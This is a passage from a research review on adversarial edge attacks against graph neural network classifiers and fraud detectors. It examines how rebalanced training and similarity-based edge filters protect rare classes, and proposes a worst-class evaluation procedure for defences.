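| Insurance | GCN | 0.694 | 0.646 | 0.601 | 0.579 |
| Insurance | GAT | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
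| Insurance | RT-GCN | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.530 | 0.536 |
| Insurance | GLSGNN | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.696 | 0.692 |

GLSGNN loses almost no performance under attack, but neither does an undefended GCN on Amazon. If the attack had made a quarter of the fraud nodes indistinguishable from benign ones, GLSGNN's ROC-AUC on Amazon would have dropped from 0.967 to about 0.85. Either the defence found nearly all the disguised nodes or, as the GCN's results suggest, the disguise was weak. The attack picks nodes and new neighbours at random instead of searching for damaging changes. Because it poisons the training data, the model may also learn from disguised nodes that still carry the fraud label. Wu and colleagues do not report recall on the altered nodes alone, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

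The insurance data also provides little evidence about rare fraud, since 5,141 of its 13,643 claims are fraudulent, or one for every 1.7 legitimate claims. GLSGNN's advantage is clearest on this graph, and it exists even before any attack.

### The alarm threshold

Most detectors give each node a fraud score, and the owner flags every node above a threshold. If an attack lowers the scores of fraudulent nodes but not of benign ones, the owner can keep the threshold and miss more fraud, or lower it to catch that fraud and flag more benign nodes as well. When fraud is rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate adds many false alarms relative to the amount of fraud. On T-Finance, one percentage point of recall is 18 fraudulent accounts, while one percentage point of false-positive rate is 376 benign accounts.

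How bad an attack looks depends on where in the ranking it moves the fraud nodes. Take 100 fraud and 9,900 benign accounts. At first, 80 fraud accounts rank at the top, followed by 200 benign accounts, the other 20 fraud accounts, and the remaining 9,700 benign ones. Consider three separate attacks:

- Attack A moves 40 of the top fraud accounts below the 200 benign ones.
- Attack B moves 4 of them to the very bottom.
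- Attack C moves all 80 below the first 50 benign accounts.

| | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.996 | 0.862 | 80% |
| Attack A | 0.988 | 0.555 | 40% |
| Attack B | 0.956 | 0.821 | 76% |
| Attack C | 0.992 | 0.388 | 80% |

Attack B lowers ROC-AUC the most, although it hides only four accounts. ROC-AUC depends on how many benign accounts rank above each fraud account, so a fraud account that drops behind 200 of the 9,900 benign accounts barely lowers it. But under attack A, an owner who can flag only 1% of benign accounts misses half of the fraud accounts detected before the attack. Doubling the limit to 200 false alarms would recover all of those accounts, as well as the 20 missed before the attack.

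Attack C produces the lowest PR-AUC but does not change recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, because the 50 benign accounts it moves to the top of the ranking are fewer than the 99 false alarms the owner accepts. A team that checks only the top 50 accounts, however, would find no fraud. A tester should therefore choose the false-alarm rate based on how many cases the owner can investigate, and report recall at that rate alongside PR-AUC.

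*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* uses PR-AUC because the many correctly classified benign cases inflate ROC-AUC. *Towards Anomaly-Aware Pre-Training* prefers PR-AUC to F1 because F1 depends on a threshold, and that threshold is unstable when there are few labels. That is a good reason when comparing models, but a deployed detector still needs a threshold, and one that ranks cases well can still have a badly chosen threshold.

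*Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) describes a detector that learns from a pool of accounts that nobody has reported and checks whether an account's features fit those of its neighbours. It sets its threshold to flag 5% of a held-out part of that pool. As legitimate behaviour drifted over time, its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%, while that of a simpler model that looks only at an account's own features rose to between 89% and 100%. An attacker could exploit this way of setting the threshold. If undetected fraud makes up 2% of the pool and gets the highest scores, only about 3% of the legitimate accounts are flagged when the detector flags 5% of the pool. The threshold is then higher than the owner intended, so more fraud passes.

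Choi and colleagues measure misclassification at each detector's default threshold, which assigns a node to the class with the higher score. On YelpChi without an attack, PC-GNN missed 59% of the targets and misclassified 17% of the other nodes, while CARE-GNN missed 30% and misclassified 23%. Part of that difference may be due to the threshold. Their results also do not show how many extra false alarms a detector would have to raise to catch the hidden fraud again.

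### Rarity or camouflage

Choi and colleagues attacked detectors on three graphs with imbalance ratios of 3.2, 5.9 and 96, and found no consistent trend between imbalance and attack success. The fraud detectors resisted attack best on the insurance graph, where fraud is rarest, but a GCN on the same graph went from missing 28% of the targets to missing nearly all. The graphs also differ in density, group size and attack budget, and Choi and colleagues note that the insurance graph's discrete features limit what a fake node can look like. They trained every detector with a class-weighted loss, so they did not test the effect of an uncorrected bias towards the benign class.

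One MonTi ablation on the fake-news graph replaced the designed features of the fake nodes with those of random existing articles, most of which are benign. CARE-GNN still misclassified 78.2% of the targets, compared with 88.8% under the full attack and 48.0% with no attack. Against GAGA, the same change removed most of the attack's effect, lowering misclassification from 43.7% to 25.7%. Ordinary-looking neighbours were therefore enough to fool CARE-GNN, but the attack on GAGA depended mostly on carefully designed features, even though the fraud share was the same for both detectors.

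The money-laundering experiments in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* come closer to comparing ratios. They use two synthetic payment networks, with about 980 and 1,960 legal transactions per illicit one, and the detector classifies transactions instead of accounts. The attacker may only redirect illicit payments to other accounts involved in laundering, so the attack adds no new benign neighbours. Redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth, while redirecting 5% lowered it by less than a twentieth. With a second detector, redirecting half lowered PR-AUC by about 3% on the first network and 24% on the one with rarer fraud.

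That gap is suggestive, but the networks differ in more than their ratios, and PR-AUC also depends on how rare fraud is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fraud with 1% false alarms, and an attack halves its recall. At a ratio of 10, precision falls from 89% to 80%. At a ratio of 1,000, it falls from 7.4% to 3.8%, a relative drop five times as large, even though the attack hid the same share of the fraud. Comparing recall at a fixed false-alarm rate avoids this problem.

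None of these studies runs the same attack, with the same budget, on benign nodes as a control. The average fake-news attack adds more than four fake articles for every article it is meant to hide. If a budget that large could also get most benign articles flagged as fraud, the high misclassification rates would be due more to the size of the budget than to any special weakness of the rare class.

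## Whether rebalanced training and graph defences protect rare classes

To protect a vulnerable rare class, a model's owner can rebalance the training so that large classes no longer dominate, or add a defence that gives suspicious edges less weight. Researchers developed rebalancing for clean graphs and usually judge defences by overall accuracy, so neither line of work directly shows whether these methods protect a rare class from a structural attack. Much of the answer has to come from the averaging model.

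### What rebalancing does to the edge count

The simplest remedy is loss reweighting. If one class has 20 labelled nodes and another has 2, multiplying the loss of the two minority nodes by 10 makes the classes count equally. Balanced Softmax, which Song, Park and Yang (2022), in *TAM*, use as a baseline, changes the scores instead of the weights. During training it adds the logarithm of each class's label count $N_k$ to that class's score $l_k$:

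$$-\log\frac{e^{l_y+\log N_y}}{\sum_k e^{l_k+\log N_k}}$$

When the majority class has 20 labels and the minority has 2, training adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the majority's score relative to the minority's, and this addition is removed at test time. The model has to learn to score minority nodes higher to compensate. If the model has a free constant for each class and training reaches its optimum, the result is an ordinary model whose threshold has moved by 2.3 in the minority's favour.

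In the averaging model, this lowers the shift $b$. With $b = 0.2$, 10 neighbours and a homophily of 0.8, a minority node took 4 added edges to misclassify and a majority node 11. With $b = 0$, both take 7. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many edges the attacker can add per node:

| Added edges per node | Classes that fall at b = 0.2 | Classes that fall at b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | none | none |
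| 4 to 6 | minority | none |
| 7 to 10 | minority | both |
| 11 or more | both | both |

Rebalancing protects minority nodes without harming the majority when the attacker has a budget of 5 edges per node. With a budget of 8, it protects no minority nodes and makes majority nodes easier to attack. Rebalancing does not change a node's neighbourhood, so minority nodes with lower homophily remain easier to attack. Overcorrecting for the imbalance makes the majority the more vulnerable class.

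Results on clean graphs are consistent with a moving threshold. Zhao and colleagues compared reweighting with their own method, GraphSMOTE, on the Twitter graph, whose test half contains about 1,020 bots. The last two columns give approximate counts calculated from the accuracy and class-averaged F score they report.

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Bots found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
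| No correction | 0.967 | 0.577 | almost none | almost none |
| Reweighting | 0.915 | 0.603 | 110 | 1,800 |
| GraphSMOTE | 0.941 | 0.636 | 100 | 900 |

The uncorrected model detects almost no bots, so an attacker has almost none to hide. Both remedies increase the number detected, but about 900 bots still escape detection without changing any edges.

### Synthetic minority nodes

GraphSMOTE adds artificial minority nodes to the training set. It first computes an embedding of each node, a short list of numbers that summarises its features and neighbourhood. For a labelled minority node $v$, it finds the nearest labelled node $u$ of the same class and places a new node at a random point between them:

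$$h_{new} = (1-\delta)\,h_v + \delta\,h_u, \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1$$

GraphSMOTE also trains a predictor to reproduce the graph's existing edges from the embeddings, then uses it to connect the new node to the graph. At an imbalance ratio of 10 on Cora, the best version raised the AUC from 0.868 to 0.917, whereas reweighting reached only 0.879. Changing only the threshold would barely affect AUC, so the synthetic nodes seem to improve the scores themselves. This could help against attacks by widening the margins of both classes, which moving $b$ cannot do.

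Later methods differ in what they synthesise. *GraphENS* is based on the hypothesis that GNNs overfit to the few neighbourhoods around minority nodes, so it creates a new node and its neighbours by combining two existing neighbourhoods. *GraphSHA* (2023) creates hard minority examples to enlarge the region that the model assigns to the minority class, and limits their influence on neighbouring classes.

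Synthetic minority nodes vary in quality. *GraphIFE* (Zeng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained GCNs at an imbalance ratio of 100 and found that synthetic nodes differed measurably from real minority nodes. Late in training, synthetic nodes also accounted for most of the minority-class loss under every method tested except GraphSMOTE. GraphIFE includes an "attacker", which perturbs features during training to make the classes more distinct but does not change edges.

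### Rebalancing a poisoned graph

All of these methods treat the graph they receive as correct, so they can amplify a poisoning attack. In the earlier example of two labelled minority nodes and 20 labelled majority nodes, suppose the attacker rewires the neighbourhood of one minority node. That node supplies 1 of 22 loss terms, or 4.5%, in ordinary training, but 25% of the total weight with reweighting. GraphSMOTE needs 18 synthetic nodes to balance the classes, and all of them are mixtures of the two minority nodes, because each is the other's nearest labelled neighbour. If half of each synthetic node is attributed to the rewired node, that node again accounts for 25%. The edge predictor also learns from the altered edges and may copy their pattern.

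If an attacker attaches majority neighbours to a labelled minority node, the node looks like the majority, but rebalanced training gives its minority label extra weight. The model will then probably misclassify majority nodes as minority, rather than the reverse.

Song and colleagues found this pattern without any attacker. On Citeseer, with an imbalance ratio of 10, majority nodes were much more likely to be mistaken for minority nodes if they were next to a labelled minority node with unusually many links to other classes. This happened with reweighting, Balanced Softmax and GraphSMOTE, and also on Wisconsin, a graph with low homophily.

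Their remedy, the topology-aware margin (TAM), weakens the training signal from such nodes. Let $D_{v,t}$ be the share of class $t$ among node $v$ and its neighbours, and $C_{y,t}$ the average of that share over the labelled nodes of $v$'s class $y$. The main part of TAM adds the following term to the score of each rival class $t$ during training:

$$-\max\left(\log\left(\frac{C_{y,y}}{D_{v,y}}\cdot\frac{D_{v,t}}{C_{y,t}}\right),\,0\right)$$

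The term is zero for a node with a typical neighbourhood. For a node with an unusual one, it lowers the rival class's score, so the node looks better classified and has less effect on the model's weights during training. A second term does the same for nodes whose neighbourhood resembles the rival class's average. Most neighbours have no label, so TAM uses the model's current predictions for them.

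TAM might work as a defence, because it discounts labelled nodes that an attacker has surrounded with majority neighbours. Suppose a labelled minority node has 8 neighbours of its own class and 2 of the majority, and the attacker adds 7 more from the majority. If the attack doesn't affect the class average that TAM compares the node with, TAM's margin term is −1.5, and the node's influence on training at the decision boundary falls from 0.50 to 0.18. But if the class has only two labelled nodes, the attacked node makes up half of that average. The term is then only −0.66 and the influence falls only to 0.34, so TAM gives the least protection to classes with the fewest labels. An attacker might even use TAM to suppress one of the class's few labels.

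An attacker who wants to hide minority nodes could instead delete the majority neighbours of labelled minority nodes, as in the earlier poisoning example. Reweighting would not have prevented the shift there, because a threshold halfway between the class averages already weights both classes equally.

Searches found no published test of GraphSMOTE, GraphENS or TAM under structural attack. Choi and colleagues attacked only detectors with a class-weighted loss, so their results cannot show whether the weighting helped. Xia and colleagues found that GraphALP, their method of augmenting imbalanced graphs, outperformed its rivals at every ratio, but they tested it with random label errors, not an attack. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *GDeR*, try to achieve both balance and robustness by choosing which samples to train on. However, their method classifies whole graphs, and they report results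 for imbalance and for corrupted data separately.

### Filtering edges by similarity

Attackers mostly add edges between dissimilar nodes, and many defences are designed to detect those edges. Before training, Jaccard filtering divides the number of features that two linked nodes share by the number that at least one of them has, and deletes the edge if the result is below a threshold.

*GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) instead scores edges inside the model, once per layer. For each edge, it computes the cosine similarity of the two nodes' current embeddings and converts it into a weight relative to the node's other neighbours. A small learned function then determines whether to cut the edge. To keep training stable, GNNGuard blends this result with the edge's weight from the previous layer.

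One experiment on Cora used Nettack to attack 40 target nodes, allowing about as many changes for each target as it had neighbours. A plain GCN then classified 25.0% of the targets correctly, compared with 52.5% with Jaccard filtering and 70.5% with GNNGuard. The targets were chosen by Nettack's usual scheme, which ignores class.

A filter of this kind cannot tell a forged edge from a genuine link between unlike nodes, and minority nodes often have more of the latter. Losing those links need not hurt, since in the averaging model a genuine majority neighbour lowers a minority node's score. What matters is how well the filter separates the two kinds of neighbour. If it keeps a share $p$ of a minority node's own-class edges and a share $q$ of its edges to the majority, including forged ones, an attacker has to add

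$$k > d\left[\frac{h(1-b)}{1+b}\cdot\frac{p}{q}-(1-h)\right]$$

edges. For a majority node, the signs of $b$ swap. With $p = q$, the filter changes nothing, however many edges it cuts.

In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined how well text similarity separates edges within classes from edges between them. On Photo, a graph of shop products, filtering edges by the best text representation could remove 80% of the edges between classes while keeping 40% of those within them. The second row of the table uses these shares as realistic values, with $b = 0.2$, 10 neighbours and a homophily of 0.8. An "aware" attacker adds only edges that pass the filter.

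| Own-class edges kept | Other-class edges kept | Minority, unaware / aware attacker | Majority, unaware / aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4 / 4 | 11 / 11 |
| 40% | 20% | 9 / 2 | 23 / 5 |
| 40% | 40% | 4 / 2 | 11 / 5 |
| 20% | 40% | 1 / 1 | 5 / 2 |

The filter may work better for some classes than others. If it performs as in the second row for the majority and as in the third for the minority, an attacker unaware of the filter needs 23 edges instead of 11 for a majority node, but still only 4 for a minority node. Overall accuracy under attack would rise, but the rare class would be no better protected. The last row describes camouflage, where fraudsters' profiles resemble those of honest users more than each other's, so a similarity filter removes the wrong edges.

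Tuning a threshold on the whole graph can hide such differences. If a graph has 1,000 majority nodes and 100 minority nodes, each with 8 neighbours of its own class, 91% of the within-class edges belong to the majority. A filter that keeps 80% of the majority's within-class edges and only 30% of the minority's still keeps 75% of all within-class edges. A tester who has labels for the test nodes can compute $p$ and $q$ for each class in minutes.

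Feature similarity is also the wrong measure for graphs in which dissimilar nodes normally link. Zhang and Zitnik say Jaccard filtering does not apply to such graphs. They adapted GNNGuard to compare nodes' positions in the local structure instead, which raised a GCN's accuracy under attack on synthetic graphs from 38.5% to 71.5%. The defender has to know in advance which kind of similarity to use, and the right kind may differ between classes.

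### Better text features revive an old defence

Lei and colleagues re-evaluated classical GNNs, robust GNNs and models built on large language models on ten graphs whose nodes, such as papers or products, carry text. GNNGuard had ranked poorly in earlier comparisons that represented text by word counts. With features from the language model RoBERTa, it was among the best defences against evasion attacks on edges. These features separate similar from dissimilar nodes more clearly than word counts do, which raises the ratio $p/q$ introduced above.

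Guardual improves the defence further by using two similarity thresholds: a lenient one during training, which leaves enough of the graph for the model to learn from, and a stricter one at test time. On Cora, it removes edges with a similarity below 0.25 in training and below 0.50 in testing. Accuracy under attack rose by about 8 points on Computer and about 11 on Photo, both of which are shopping graphs.

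However, GNNGuard did much worse when the attacker rewrote the text of the nodes, because it then relied on the wrong similarities, while a plain GCN held up fairly well. This weakness matters especially for a rare class of bots, because a fraudster controls the text of a fake profile. Lei and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so they do not show how GNNGuard's gains and losses divide among classes.

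### Low-degree nodes under defences

The best evidence that defences protect some nodes less than others concerns degree, the number of neighbours a node has. In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues used Metattack to add 25% more edges, then compared all test nodes with those that had at most 5 neighbours. The SVD defence replaces the graph with a simplified approximation, and De2GNN is the paper's own defence. The figures are accuracies in percent.

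| Graph | Nodes | GCN | Jaccard | SVD | De2GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | all | 45.7 | 72.3 | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| Cora | 5 neighbours or fewer | 44.0 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| Citeseer | all | 49.9 | 70.2 | 62.7 | 71.7 |
| Citeseer | 5 neighbours or fewer | 47.8 | 69.3 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Pubmed | all | 56.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Pubmed | 5 neighbours or fewer | 57.9 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 84.9 |

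The gaps look small partly because most nodes have few neighbours and so appear in both rows. If four in five nodes have low degree, Jaccard's 1-point gap on Cora means it does about 5 points worse on them than on the rest. On Pubmed, though, SVD does slightly better on low-degree nodes.

On Cora and Citeseer, Jaccard filtering improved accuracy over the undefended GCN by about one point more for low-degree nodes than for all nodes, which also complicates the claim of bias. Low-degree nodes were still classified less accurately.

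A gap between high-degree and low-degree nodes also does not establish a gap between classes, since a minority class made up of hubs could benefit from this bias and still suffer from a poor $p/q$. Fang and colleagues did not split their results by class.

De2GNN's treatment of low-degree nodes could harm rare classes. After removing dissimilar edges, it trains a surrogate model to predict each node's class. When the prediction for a low-degree node is confident, De2GNN links that node to several others that the surrogate places in the same class. If the surrogate confidently misclassifies a minority node as a majority one, the defence adds majority neighbours to it, much as an attacker would. A tester can check this by counting, for each class, how many of the added edges join nodes with the same true label.

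### Attacks that know the defence

In the filtering table, an attacker who knew the filter needed only 2 forged edges for a minority node, compared with 4 when there was no defence. The filter had removed most of the node's genuine neighbours, so each forged edge that passed the filter had more influence.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and selected seven, including Jaccard filtering and GNNGuard, before running any experiments. They then designed an adaptive attack for each, one that takes the defence into account. Across a range of attack budgets, robustness was on average 40% lower under these attacks than under attacks that ignored the defence. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with the same care. Changing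 2% of the edges reduced accuracy with the SVD defence to below 24%.

Breaking a defence did not always take long. A first working attack on Jaccard filtering took about half an hour, and one on SVD took three days. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates, for example which edges it discards.
2. Try simple attacks first, such as edge changes that worked against a related model.
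3. Attack the defended model itself with gradients.
4. Where a component blocks or distorts the gradients, replace it with a smooth substitute while planning the attack, and restore it for the final test.
5. Use a loss that does not waste edge changes on nodes already misclassified.
6. Tune the attack's settings.

Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, which filters edges and cannot restore deleted ones. An attack that only adds edges would not reveal this weakness.

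Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs as a quick first check for new defences. A defence that fails on them is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for a particular model damaged it more than any attack transferred from another. The researchers grouped their individual targets by degree, so their results do not show which classes were harmed most.

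Adaptive testing has since spread, but unevenly. Lei and colleagues attacked GNNGuard by forging only edges between nodes whose similarity was above a chosen limit. The attack was strongest when that limit was close to GNNGuard's own threshold. With a lower limit, GNNGuard removed many of the forged edges, and with a higher one, the remaining edges did less harm. The attack's effect also depends on the attacker's text features. On Cora, a GCN using one language model's features kept 72.4% accuracy when the attacker planned with word counts, but 63.0% when the attacker used the same features as the GCN. In October 2026, *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* still described performance under defence-aware attacks as an open challenge.

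### Unequal protection in image classifiers

Research on images has measured how much a defence protects each class, which research on graphs has not. The usual defence for images is adversarial training, in which the model trains on images that an attack has altered.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with equally large classes. The model correctly classified 93% of clean car images and 67% of attacked ones, but only 65% of clean cat images and 17% of attacked ones. A defence can therefore leave one class nearly unprotected even when all classes are the same size, so poor robustness in a rare class doesn't prove that rarity is the cause.

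*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021), by Wu, Liu and colleagues, combined adversarial training with rebalancing methods on image datasets with imbalanced classes. Rebalancing easily improved accuracy on clean images, but some of the apparent gains in robustness vanished under stronger attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024), by Yue, Mou and colleagues, found that Balanced Softmax alone achieved about as much as the 2021 paper's more elaborate method.

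Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* that giving rare classes more weight during adversarial training sharply reduced performance on the common ones. This resembles the trade-off in the averaging model, where the majority's edge count falls as the minority's rises. The similarity is only suggestive, because the study used images, which an attacker alters separately, whereas one forged edge in a graph can affect many nodes.

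### Judging a defence by its worst class

In an example with invented numbers, three models are tested on 950 majority and 50 minority nodes, and each model faces the strongest attack found against it. The third model ignores edges, so edge changes cannot affect it.

| Accuracy under attack | Undefended GNN | Defended GNN | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 68.9% | 80.8% | 75.2% |
| Majority | 70% | 84% | 76% |
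| Minority | 48% | 20% | 60% |

By overall accuracy the defence is a clear success. For the minority it is worse than no defence, and both GNNs are worse than discarding the graph. A procedure that would reveal this is:

1. Train the undefended model, the defended model and a features-only model on the same splits. Tune all three for balanced accuracy. If the defence comes with rebalancing, also train each part alone, to see which one causes any change.
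2. Record every class's accuracy on the clean graph. For an edge filter, record $p$ and $q$ for each class as well.
3. Attack each model with every class in turn as the target. Include at least one attack adapted to that model, and allow deletions as well as additions.
4. For poisoning, rerun the whole pipeline on the altered graph, including the creation of synthetic nodes and the choice of thresholds.
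5. At each budget, keep the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved for each class. Then compare the models by their worst class, which may not be the same class for each model.
6. Repeat over splits and report the uncertainty.

The comparison should also include precision, because a rebalanced model can raise accuracy on the rare class just by assigning more nodes to it. If the defended model does worse on the rare class than the features-only model at attack budgets the owner considers realistic, the owner could use the features-only model for decisions about that class and keep the GNN for the rest.
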